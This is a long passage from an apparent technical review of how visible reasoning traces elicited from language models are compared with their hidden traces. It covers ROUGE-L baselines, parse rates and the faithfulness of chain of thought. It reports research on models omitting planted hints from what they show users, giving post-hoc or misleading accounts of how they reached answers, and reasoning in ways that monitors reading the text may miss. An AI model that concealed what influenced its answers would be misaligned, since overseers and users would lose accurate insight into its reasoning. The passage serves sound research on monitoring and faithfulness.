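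The 0.197 is even stranger, because it also compares exposed and internal traces from the same run, yet it is closer to the control's score than to any of the other four values. Zeros for failed responses can't fully explain it, because they would lower every kind of score by the same proportion. Between the test that gave 0.730 and the one that gave 0.197, ROUGE-L fell by 73%, but a score that matches individual reasoning steps fell by only 30%. A change in the ROUGE settings can't be the whole cause either, because it wouldn't have affected the step score. The texts were probably different. Qwen3-32B has the same problem, with an R12 of 0.209 in this test and 0.640 in the untruncated table. Lu and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy either, and it matters because this test was designed to show whether an exposed trace matches its own run in particular.

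The released training data includes the internal and exposed traces of thousands of Qwen3-14B responses, so anyone could recompute R12 for them with stated settings. That would show whether 0.62 or 0.73 is more accurate for responses that parsed. It would not explain the 0.197 unless Lu and colleagues also released the traces from that test.

For now, 0.618 is the most useful figure to quote for Qwen3-14B, as long as the 78.2% parse rate is quoted with it. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In all three tables that include a control, the eliciting prompt scores between 3.7 and 4.7 times as high as the control.

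### The responses that did not parse

An average over parsed responses covers 391 of the 500 questions under the best prompt and 480 under the control. The two sets of questions differ, and the missing questions are probably not a random sample. A response may fail to parse if the model runs out of space before it finishes a long exposed trace. Long traces are probably also the hardest to copy, so leaving them out would make R12 too high. But a model might copy its reasoning faithfully in a layout that the program doesn't recognise, and leaving those responses out would make R12 too low.

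Lu and colleagues also found failures on this scale beyond the 500 questions, when they later used 10,000 questions to build training data. About 80% of Qwen3-14B's responses (8,046) passed the same kind of check, compared with about 63% of Qwen3-32B's (6,291).

Other researchers have dealt with the problem in ways that would work here. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages bias a model's yes-or-no judgements, could not extract an answer from 7.09% of 84,088 responses. It recalculated the main effect after filling in the missing answers in the most favourable and the least favourable way. Applied to Lu and colleagues' untruncated scores, this means giving every failed response an R12 of 0 and then an R12 of 1:

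| Prompt | Parsed only | Failures scored 0 | Failures scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| Best example-based prompt | 0.618 | 0.483 | 0.701 |

The gap is large even in the least favourable combination, 0.483 against 0.175. Selection could change the size of the effect a good deal but can't have created it.

Whether the average includes responses that failed to parse can reverse smaller comparisons. The weakest of the 24 prompts has an R12 of 0.129, slightly below the 0.132 of the control, which simply asks, so the prompt appears not to help. But only 51.8% of its responses parsed. If these averages count failures as zero, R12 for the responses that did parse was about 0.249, nearly twice the control's 0.138.

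*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which tested how models perform when their input or output is compressed, had the same problem when measuring accuracy. It counted answers as wrong if its program could not extract them. Some models then seemed to improve when they wrote less, partly because the program handled short outputs better. For the small model Gemma-4-E4B, the share of answers extracted rose by 38.7 percentage points. The researchers did not report such gains where fewer than 95% of the uncompressed responses could be parsed. Qwen3-14B would meet that threshold under the control prompt but not under the best one.

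A 95% rule would exclude most of the evidence on exposed traces, so reporting the parse rate beside every score is more practical. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the rate for each model and prompt on a different task, and warns against judging a model by its agreement score alone if it rarely gives an answer that a program can extract. In that study 98.49% of outputs were valid, so the warning hardly affected the results. It matters much more at 78.2%, or at the 61.0% that Lu and colleagues report for Qwen3-32B.

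### Differences between models

Lu and colleagues also ran the elicitation on other open-weight models. They report these results in two sets, and two models appear in both. The visible lengths are from the first set.

| Model | Visible tokens | R12, first set (parsed) | R12, second set (parsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1,115 | 0.618 (78.2%) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 895 | 0.640 (61.0%) | 0.541 (84.6%) |
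| Qwen3.6-27B | 942 | 0.621 (77.4%) | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 861 | 0.618 (82.2%) | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 203 | 0.255 (88.8%) | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 542 | 0.188 (89.8%) | 0.394 (100.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | – | – | 0.325 (99.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 0.869 (89.1%) |

Four models in the first set, including Google's Gemma-4-31B, have R12 scores within 0.022 of each other. The other two score far lower, and both wrote less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.255 and wrote only 203 visible tokens on average. If its internal traces averaged around 1,400 tokens, that score would be close to the maximum for so short a text, and the model would have copied a small part of its reasoning almost perfectly. If its internal traces were much shorter, the same score would mean it copied them badly. Precision and recall would distinguish these two cases.

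Qwen3-235B-A22B looks like the most resistant model in the first set, and Lu and colleagues describe it that way. In the second set, its R12 is more than twice as high, and every response parsed. Scoring failed responses as zero can't explain this gap, because the first set's parse rate would have to be much lower than 89.8%. It might explain the gap for Qwen3-32B, whose R12 is 0.640 in the first set and 0.541 in the second. Dividing 0.541 by the parse rate of 0.846 gives 0.639, almost the same as the first score. The second set may therefore count failures as zero while the first leaves them out, which is a reason not to rank models across the two sets.

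DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest R12, 0.869, and a second version of the prompt gave 0.850. If responses that failed to parse count as zero here too, those that parsed averaged about 0.975, which is close to verbatim. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also by far the largest model in the table, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied far less, at 0.325, so resistance does not simply grow with size.

The paper's ethics statement says that the researchers did not target commercial systems, but an appendix to the revised version reports a test on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its responses parsed 94.0% of the time and contained an average of 1,607 tokens of visible reasoning, more than any model in the first set. R12 can't be calculated for it because Google does not release the internal trace. The length and tidy structure of the visible text are compatible with either a close copy of that trace or a long,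 newly written explanation.

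## What would two traces score if nothing had been copied?

Overlap scores, such as the R12 of 0.618 for Qwen3-14B and 0.255 for gpt-oss-20b, need to be compared with the scores of texts that nobody copied from each other, rather than with zero. Any two English texts share some words, and two solutions to the same problem share more. A model that solves one problem twice will also repeat some of its own phrases. All of this raises ROUGE-L even when nothing has been copied.

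### Random sequences

The lowest reference point is the score of two random texts. In the 1970s, Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff proved that if two texts each have n words, all picked at random from k equally likely ones, the average length of their LCS divided by n approaches a constant that depends only on k. When two texts are equally long, that ratio equals the ROUGE-L F1, so two long random texts would score the Chvátal–Sankoff constant for k.

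Nobody knows the exact constants. For two symbols the constant is at least 0.788, so two long, unrelated records of coin flips would score about 0.8. The constant falls as the vocabulary grows, and for a large vocabulary of k symbols it is close to 2/√k, as Kiwi, Loebl and Matoušek proved in *Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets*.

The formula follows from the table that programs use to compute the LCS. Two texts of n words give n² cells. In each cell, the row's word and the column's word have a 1 in k chance of matching, so there are about n²/k matches. A common subsequence is a chain of matches in which each match lies below and to the right of the one before. Mathematicians studying random orderings had shown that the longest such chain through N randomly scattered points contains about 2√N points. Substituting n²/k for N gives 2n/√k, and dividing by n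 gives 2/√k.

| Equally likely words | Average ROUGE-L by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.788 |
| 4 | at least 0.599 |
| 10 | at least 0.387 |
| 1,000 | about 0.063 |
| 10,000 | about 0.020 |

The formula doesn't work for small vocabularies. With k = 4, it gives any two sequences a score of 1, as if they were identical. The table also shows why researchers should compare traces word by word rather than letter by letter. With only a few dozen symbols, unrelated traces would score much higher.

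For sequences of different lengths, r and s, Kiwi and colleagues put the LCS at about 2√(rs/k), though they prove this only for fairly short sequences. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, shortening the exposed trace to one fifth the length of the internal trace lowers the chance F1 from 0.063 to 0.047 and the highest possible F1 from 1 to 0.333. The chance F1 is therefore 14% of the maximum for the short trace, compared with 6% for a full-length one.

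### Unrelated text in English

Real text uses some words, such as "the", "so" and "is", much more often than others, and each occurrence of these words in one text can match many occurrences in the other.

Suppose ten common words make up 30% of each text, in equal shares and random order, and the other 70% are words so rare they almost never match. Deleting the rare words leaves two random sequences with a vocabulary of ten, and their LCS is at least 0.387 of their length. The full texts therefore score at least 0.3 × 0.387, or 0.116, which is nearly twice the score for random texts with a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common words.

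The average score expected by chance also has an upper limit. *Optimal alignments of longest common subsequences and their path properties* (2014) gives an inequality based on how often a random word from one sequence matches a random word from the other. In this example they match 0.9% of the time, so the average score is at most about 0.23.

Real off-topic text falls inside that range. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) examined ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for a paragraph or more, with about 12 human answers to each. The researchers scored several texts against the human answers:

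| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer to some other question | 0.162 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 0.200 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 0.212 |

An answer on an unrelated topic scored three quarters as high as a real one. The 0.162 is probably a little high as a floor for traces, because ELI5 scoring keeps the best match among all the human answers, while R12 compares one pair of texts. The result for the repeated question also matters for traces, because reasoning models often begin by restating the problem, and two traces that both do so will overlap before the solution begins.

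A statistical test against randomness would not be much help. *Simulations, Computations, and Statistics for Longest Common Subsequences* (2017) develops a test of whether two sequences have a longer LCS than two random ones would. Kiwi and colleagues proved that the LCS of long random sequences is almost always close to its average. Because English repeats common words so often, two English texts typically have an LCS well above the average for 1,000 equally likely words. A test based on that model would therefore give a significant result for almost any two long English texts, which would show little more than that both traces were in English.

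A better control is to compare each exposed trace with internal traces from other questions. This doesn't require running the model again, since a study with 500 questions already has 249,500 mismatched pairs. The mismatched pairs contain the same common words and stock phrases as the real ones, and the same program splits both into words. If the researchers also match the pairs for length and the real pairs still have a higher R12, the difference must come from the question or from copying.

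The score depends on which other question is used. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, the longest answer to the most similar training question scored 0.207, almost as high as a human answer to the right question. In a sample of 300 ELI5 questions, 81% had a paraphrase in the training data. Collections of mathematics problems can also contain near-duplicates that differ only in their numbers. It would be sensible to report one control from random questions and another from questions on the same topic. Lu and colleagues' overlap tables include neither control.

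### Two runs of the same model

A model's word choice is partly random, so two traces it writes for the same question differ. In Lu and colleagues' example about the ties, the ordinary internal trace and the internal trace from the eliciting run open with the same three sentences and then diverge. The run-to-run baseline is the overlap between independent traces like these.

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, measured this score for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. They wanted to study reasoning elicited from closed models, so they first checked how elicited text compares with internal traces they could read. They collected ten internal and ten exposed traces from each model for each of 80 competition mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared ten random pairs of internal traces and ten random pairs of one internal and one exposed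 trace.

The models' hidden reasoning was switched off in the runs that produced the exposed traces, so there was no internal trace to copy and R12 does not exist. The comparison between internal and exposed traces is closest to R02, which also compares texts from separate runs.

| Model | Pair | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | 5-gram Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two internal traces | 0.613 | 0.198 | 0.017 |
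| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Internal and exposed | 0.538 | 0.188 | 0.017 |
| GLM-5.2 | Two internal traces | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
| GLM-5.2 | Internal and exposed | 0.465 | 0.171 | 0.008 |

The same pair of traces scores about 0.6 on ROUGE-1 and about 0.02 on 5-gram Jaccard because the model reused its vocabulary but almost none of its phrasing. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and two long solutions to one problem use mostly the same words: the quantities in the question, the names of the operations, and a lot of "so" and "let". The 5-gram Jaccard counts only shared runs of five words. If the traces are similar in length, a score of 0.017 means that about one in thirty of the distinct runs in one trace also occurs in the other.

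This makes the 5-gram Jaccard a good detector of copying. Suppose a model copied its internal trace but replaced one word in ten at random. ROUGE-L would be about 0.9. Each replacement breaks every five-word run that contains it, so only 59% of the runs would survive and the Jaccard would be about 0.42. ROUGE-L is about 4.5 times as high for this copy as for independent traces, while the Jaccard is about 25 times as high.

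Luo and colleagues conclude that the exposed traces resemble the internal ones in content, partly because the scores for the two kinds of pair are often close. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an exposed trace is nearly as close to an internal trace as a second internal trace would be. But ROUGE-L only weakly supports this conclusion. If off-topic English scores around 0.16, another solution to the same problem by the same model scores only about 0.04 higher, and a score of 0.188 is hard to interpret within such a narrow range. A control with internal traces from other problems would show how much of the 0.188 comes from both traces addressing the same problem, but the table doesn't include one.

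The Jaccard also separates the two models more clearly than ROUGE-L does. For GLM-5.2, ROUGE-L is 13% lower for the mixed pairs than for two internal traces, while the Jaccard is more than 50% lower. GLM-5.2 evidently phrased its visible reasoning differently from its internal reasoning. For both models, the visible traces were typically about 1.4 times as long as the internal ones. By the chance formula, a length difference of that size lowers ROUGE-L by less than 2%, so length probably explains little of the 13% drop.

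The run-to-run baseline shows how high R01 and R02 can reasonably go. Even if an eliciting prompt had no effect on a model's reasoning, r0 and r1 would still come from separate runs, and on Luo and colleagues' problems they would score about 0.2 against each other. A reader who expected a score near 1 would wrongly conclude that the prompt had completely changed the model's reasoning.

The figure of 0.2 does not carry over to other studies. In Lu and colleagues' untruncated table, Qwen3-14B has an R01 of 0.337 and an R02 of 0.322. These scores could be higher because the traces are shorter, even if Qwen3-14B is no more consistent from run to run. Some of Lu and colleagues' questions, like the one about the ties, are much easier than competition problems, and easy questions usually lead to shorter traces, so a shared three-sentence opening makes up more of the text.

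The baseline also depends on sampling settings. If the model always picked the most likely word, two runs would be nearly identical and the baseline would approach 1. Each study therefore needs its own baseline, measured with the same model, questions and settings as its main test. The easiest way to get one is to collect r0 twice.

### Text written without sight of the hidden trace

A reconstruction gives another reference point, because its writer never saw the original. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1's real traces with reconstructions made from the question and the answer alone. Reconstructions from two versions of their specialised model scored 0.280 and 0.217 on ROUGE-L and averaged 6,021 and 5,434 tokens, close to the real traces' average of 6,131. A general-purpose model prompted to do the same task scored 0.180, with texts about one sixth as long as the real traces.

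Giving the models a summary of the reasoning raised their scores less than one might expect. The two specialised versions rose to 0.292 and 0.248, while the general-purpose model fell very slightly, to 0.176. Most of the overlap seems to come from what anyone could work out from the question and answer, and from the usual style of reasoning traces.

A text written without access to the trace can reach 0.28, so an R12 near that, such as gpt-oss-20b's 0.255, does not show on its own that the model drew on its internal trace. It also doesn't show that the model didn't, because its exposed traces were so short. The scores for Qwen3-14B (0.618) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.869) are far above the range.

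| Texts compared | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random texts, 1,000 equally likely words | about 0.06 |
| Off-topic human answer and human answers | 0.162 |
| Internal and exposed traces from separate runs (Luo and colleagues) | 0.171–0.188 |
| Two internal traces from separate runs (Luo and colleagues) | 0.196–0.198 |
| Human answers to the same question | 0.212 |
| Full-length reconstruction from question and answer, and real trace (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.217–0.280 |

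The order of the rows in the middle of this table means little, because the texts come from different models and datasets, and the researchers may have split them into words differently. The human answers are explanations for a general audience, Luo and colleagues used competition mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and logic. The scores therefore don't show that an outsider (0.280) can imitate a model's reasoning better than the model can repeat it (0.198). Zhang and colleagues do not report DeepSeek-R1's run-to-run baseline on their questions, and it might well be higher than 0.280.

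The table does support a rough range of about 0.16 to 0.28 for real texts that nobody copied, if they are long enough. A researcher can take this into account by calculating what fraction of the distance from a baseline b to a perfect match a score covers, which is (R12 − b) / (1 − b). With b = 0.2 as a stand-in, Qwen3-14B's 0.618 becomes 0.52 and gpt-oss-20b's 0.255 becomes 0.07.

The formula converts the 0.141 that Qwen3-14B scored when Lu and colleagues asked it to repeat its reasoning into −0.07. The visible text was short, which lowers the score and helps explain how a model describing its own work could score below zero. For short texts, the formula should use the highest possible F1 instead of 1, and the baseline should come from texts of the same length.

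### Own run or another run?

Suppose a model solves the problem again in its visible reply without using its internal trace. The exposed trace will still resemble the internal one, because the same model wrote both about the same question. But it will resemble the internal traces from other runs on that question just as much. If the model copies, the exposed trace will be much closer to the internal trace from its own run than to any other. Comparing the similarity within a run to the similarity across runs therefore cancels out everything the runs have in common, including the question, the prompt and the model's style.

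Lu and colleagues ran this test on two models. They ran the eliciting prompt several times per question and compared each exposed trace with the internal traces from the same run and from other runs. They also counted how often the internal trace from the same run scored highest. Besides ROUGE-L, they used BERTScore (which compares words by their meaning in context), AlignScore (which estimates whether one text is consistent with another), and a score that matches individual reasoning steps.

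| Model | Score | Own run | Other runs | Right trace picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | ROUGE-L | 0.197 | 0.181 | 33.16% |
| Qwen3-14B | BERTScore | 0.615 | 0.605 | 32.73% |
| Qwen3-14B | AlignScore | 0.547 | 0.512 | 40.91% |
| Qwen3-14B | Step score | 0.686 | 0.657 | 29.55% |
| Qwen3-32B | ROUGE-L | 0.209 | 0.191 | 33.97% |
| Qwen3-32B | BERTScore | 0.627 | 0.617 | 42.42% |
| Qwen3-32B | AlignScore | 0.546 | 0.509 | 47.30% |
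| Qwen3-32B | Step score | 0.747 | 0.718 | 29.49% |

Whether ROUGE-L's 33% for Qwen3-14B is a good result depends on how many traces there were to choose from, and Lu and colleagues say only that they made "multiple" runs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time with two candidates, 33.3% with three, 25% with four and 10% with ten. If there were three, ROUGE-L did no better than guessing.

All eight percentages are below 50%, which practically rules out two candidates. Three would be slightly odd, because the step score would then do worse than guessing for both models, even though it is higher on average for traces from the same run. This could still happen if there were many ties and Lu and colleagues counted them as failures. Four or more seems more likely. ROUGE-L would then have beaten guessing, but it still picked the wrong trace two times out of three.

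The samples may also have been small: 40.91% is 9 out of 22, 29.55% is 13 out of 44, and 42.42% is 14 out of 33. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if the samples were that small, differences of a few points mean nothing.

The average margin is also hard to interpret. For Qwen3-14B it is 0.016, about 2% of the distance from the other-run score of 0.181 to a perfect match. This margin could arise if every exposed trace were slightly closer to its own run, or if one trace in fifty were an exact copy and the rest had no connection with their own run beyond the question. Only the distribution of the individual scores could distinguish these two cases.

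Taken alone, this test would suggest that little of each exposed trace came from its own run. But if own-run scores had been around 0.6, as in the main experiment, and other-run scores around 0.18, matching by ROUGE-L would have identified the right trace nearly every time. Since the two experiments probably used different texts, the test can't confirm or refute the main result.

The main experiment contains a rough version of the same test, though Lu and colleagues don't present it as one. R12 compares the exposed trace with the internal trace from its own run, and R02 compares the same exposed trace with an internal trace from another run. The exposed text is identical in both comparisons, so its length should affect them in much the same way. These are the scores from the untruncated tables:

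| Model | Own run (R12) | Ordinary run (R02) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, simply asked to repeat | 0.141 | 0.169 | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.322 | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 | 0.292 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.621 | 0.158 | 0.463 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.618 | 0.355 | 0.263 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.255 | 0.222 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.188 | 0.088 | 0.100 |

For Qwen3-14B the difference is 0.296, about 18 times the margin in the dedicated test. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to repeat its reasoning, the visible text was no closer to its own run than to an ordinary one, so there is no sign of copying. For gpt-oss-20b the difference is small, and its R12 could mostly reflect what any two of its traces on the same question share.

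The ordinary run used a different prompt, which weakens this comparison. If the eliciting prompt changes how the model reasons, r1 and r2 will both differ from r0, and the gap will widen even if r2 is not a copy of r1. Qwen3.6-27B has the largest gap and also the lowest R01 of the six models (0.208), so a change in its reasoning may account for part of the gap.

A clean test would take the other-run traces from further runs of the same eliciting prompt, score them with the same settings as the main experiment, and state how many there were. It should also use the 5-gram Jaccard or a similar metric, because arbitrary choices of wording identify a run better than its mathematics does. In the example about the ties, all three traces divide 8 by 20, but in the ordinary trace Stephen is "going to pick one randomly", while in the exposed trace and its own internal trace he is "choosing one randomly".

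## Does high overlap show that the visible trace is faithful?

A researcher who finds a high R12 may want to conclude that the user has seen how the model reached its answer. The argument for that conclusion goes like this:

1. The exposed trace matches the internal trace.
2. The internal trace reflects the computation and the influences that produced the answer.
3. Therefore, the exposed trace reflects them too.

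R12 is evidence only that the two texts match, though that evidence can be very strong. Real texts that nobody copied score about 0.16 to 0.28, so if a thousand-word exposed trace scores 0.95 against the internal trace from its own run, the model almost certainly copied it. A score that high means less for ten words about an easy sum, which a model may word the same way every time. In either case, R12 would be the same if the internal trace had little to do with how the model got its answer.

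In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a trace is faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps and not on something unstated, and the trace includes every causally important factor. The trace doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model. They also require sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

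They give the example of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose the prompt includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model writes 32 in its last step without mentioning the hint. If the model then copied this trace word for word into its reply, R12 would be 1, but the user would still not know where the 32 came from.

### One missing sentence

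A visible trace can be unfaithful even if it copies nearly all of a completely faithful internal trace. Suppose a 1,000-word internal trace includes a 20-word statement that the model is relying on a hint planted in the question, and the visible trace copies everything except that statement. The LCS is 980 words, so F1 is 2 × 980 / (1,000 + 980), or 0.99.

Suppose a different exposed trace keeps the sentence about the hint but leaves out 200 words of repeated arithmetic. Its F1 is 1,600 / 1,800, or 0.889. ROUGE-L scores the misleading trace well above the honest one because it weights every word equally.

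The measured scores are low enough to allow many such omissions. Lu and colleagues report the highest R12, 0.869, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If an exposed trace with that score were a pure extract, it would omit about 232 of every thousand words of the internal reasoning, enough for eleven sentences as long as the one about the hint. Even at 0.975, the rough estimate for the responses that parsed, about 49 of every thousand words could be missing.

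Models often leave this kind of information out of their ordinary replies. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks and added misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the internal trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

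| Internal trace | Visible answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 55.4% |
| Omits it | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Omits it | Omits it | 11.8% |

When the internal trace mentioned the hint, the visible answer left it out 63% of the time, but this varied widely by model. For gpt-oss-120b, the internal trace mentioned the hint in 93.0% of 819 cases, and the visible answer never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared in the internal trace but not the visible answer in only 19.6% of cases.

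These ordinary answers mentioned the hint in only 32.8% of cases, whereas an exact copy of the internal trace would have mentioned it in 87.8%. That difference is why a high R12 is useful. But the answers weren't elicited copies of the trace, so they don't show how often an exposed trace would omit the hint.

The 87.8% is probably too high, though. Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a model could easily use without referring to the hint, and a long internal trace has more chances to contain one of them.

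A researcher could test an elicitation for omissions by planting hints in the questions and counting how often r1 mentions a hint that r2 leaves out. This would be much more informative than measuring R12 more precisely.

### Hints that the internal trace leaves out

Hint experiments also test whether the internal trace is faithful. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace should mention the hint. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the remaining cases, even a perfect copy of the trace would have left out the hint's influence.

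Young's figures are much more favourable, with only 12.2% of internal traces containing no mention. The two studies used different sets of models, and according to Young, the choice of classifier for detecting mentions can alone change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

In another study, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them, and the results appear to support this. Mehta ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials when asked only to think step by step, but said yes in 99.4% when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints.

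The 20.7% does not measure faithfulness, however, because it includes trials in which the model didn't follow the hint. In one of Mehta's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers that GDP stands for gross domestic product, without mentioning a tag that marks a different option as verified. If the tag had no effect on the answer, omitting it doesn't make the trace unfaithful.

Mehta's counts allow a rough correction. In the main experiment, 3,008 responses didn't mention the hint, and the model chose the hinted answer in only 382 of them (13%). The other 87% were correct or wrong in some other way. Only the 382 matter for faithfulness, and some of those could be mistakes the model would have made without a hint.

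The 99.4% is doubtful too. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none, so the follow-up question may also have prompted some false confessions. The 99.4% also conflicts with Mehta's classification of 317 of the 382 silent cases as "denied" in the follow-up, because the reported rates allow only about 33 denials. Mehta doesn't explain the conflict, but the follow-up asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it, so perhaps these models admitted noticing the hint and denied the influence.

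Mehta also searched the models' responses, and some of these models don't return their internal traces. GPT-5.2's responses mentioned the hint in only 2.0% of trials, but its hidden reasoning may have mentioned it far more often, as gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did in Young's study. A low rate in visible text isn't enough to tell whether the hidden reasoning also left out the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more general objection to hint experiments, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a model's computation may not fit neatly into a sequence of steps. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this might happen: a model makes many small choices as it reasons, and a hint can influence some of them while each step still looks plausible. The written steps would then still help produce the answer, and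 the trace would be incomplete rather than made up.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole trace as a sham when it omits a hint. But high overlap still doesn't show that the trace is faithful. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, a user who reads only the plausible steps has missed the main reason for it.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model may also settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if it were still working the problem out. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's activations into next-word probabilities. After each step of a trace, they counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether it had appeared in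 the text yet.

The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatch events were at steps where the probability of the answer hardly changed. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret these steps as reasoning written after the model had already settled on an answer. In further tests, changing or cutting these steps reduced accuracy only slightly, which supports that interpretation.

The gap was especially large on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 98.3% of the problems right, but its internal commitment matched its text on only 32.9% of steps.

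The agreement score measures timing, so it doesn't show that 38.1% of all reasoning steps are fake. If a model works out an answer internally and then writes a correct derivation that ends with it, most of the steps may count as mismatches. A step also counts as a mismatch if the text already contains the answer, perhaps because the model restated the options, but the answer's probability is still low. And the logit lens may miss an answer that the model represents in a more complicated way.

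Performative reasoning seems to be more common on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probes could predict the answer much earlier than a monitor reading the text could, particularly on MMLU questions that mainly require recall. The researchers found more genuine reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Using the probes to stop the models early saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

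Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's belief. So these passages are some of the better evidence in a trace about what was happening inside the model. But a model might cut them when it tidies its reasoning for the user, and cutting a few would lower R12 very little.

A model's explanation of an answer may be mathematically correct but describe a different method from the one the model used. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined features for calculating sums with something like a lookup table, including a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

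The model gave that account after it had answered, so this is evidence about explanations given on request, not directly about internal traces. But a model could write the same textbook method in its hidden channel and then copy it into the reply. R12 would then be 1, even though the user would have read a copy of a description of carrying digits, which is not what the model did.

Newer models may leave less text to compare. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. OpenAI says the model seems to have "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". With written reasoning switched off, it can do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this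 way may have grown about tenfold.

R12 could rise as the internal trace gets shorter, because a model can copy three lines perfectly much more easily than three pages. If the internal trace is empty, there is nothing for R12 to measure.

One of OpenAI's tests also reverses the pattern that Young found. OpenAI added information to a set of health questions, which shifted Astra's answers. The reasons in the internal trace looked independent of that information, so its influence was hard to detect there. But Astra's final answers mentioned using the information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In a case like this, an exact copy of the internal trace could be less informative than the final answer.

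### When the model needs to write

This evidence against the faithfulness of visible traces is weaker for hard problems. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's propensity to think out loud and its need to. A model that merely tends to write out its reasoning could stop without losing accuracy. But when a problem is hard enough that the model needs its reasoning trace as working memory, a visible trace that closely copies it shows the user part of the computation.

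METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work such as a sum or a brainteaser. The problems weren't multiple choice, so the models were unlikely to guess correctly, and a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

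METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have decoded the clue without writing. It found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is impressive, but it depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness. A trace passes if it shows every major step, even if it gives a false account of where the steps came from. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the trace passes because it shows all the working, even though it attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues. So a trace can contain the whole calculation without disclosing that it came from a clue. METR's instructions also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

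Later models show a similar difference between simple and complex hints. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families. The models silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they picked the same answers without a hint, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint wrote out the calculation. As Dhoot points out, some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't work them out, so the result doesn't show that the models tend to disclose the hints they use.

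Whether a model needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Most of the models Dhoot tested could not multiply multi-digit numbers without it, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. A researcher relying on this argument therefore has to check it again for each new model, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the argument will apply to fewer tasks over time.

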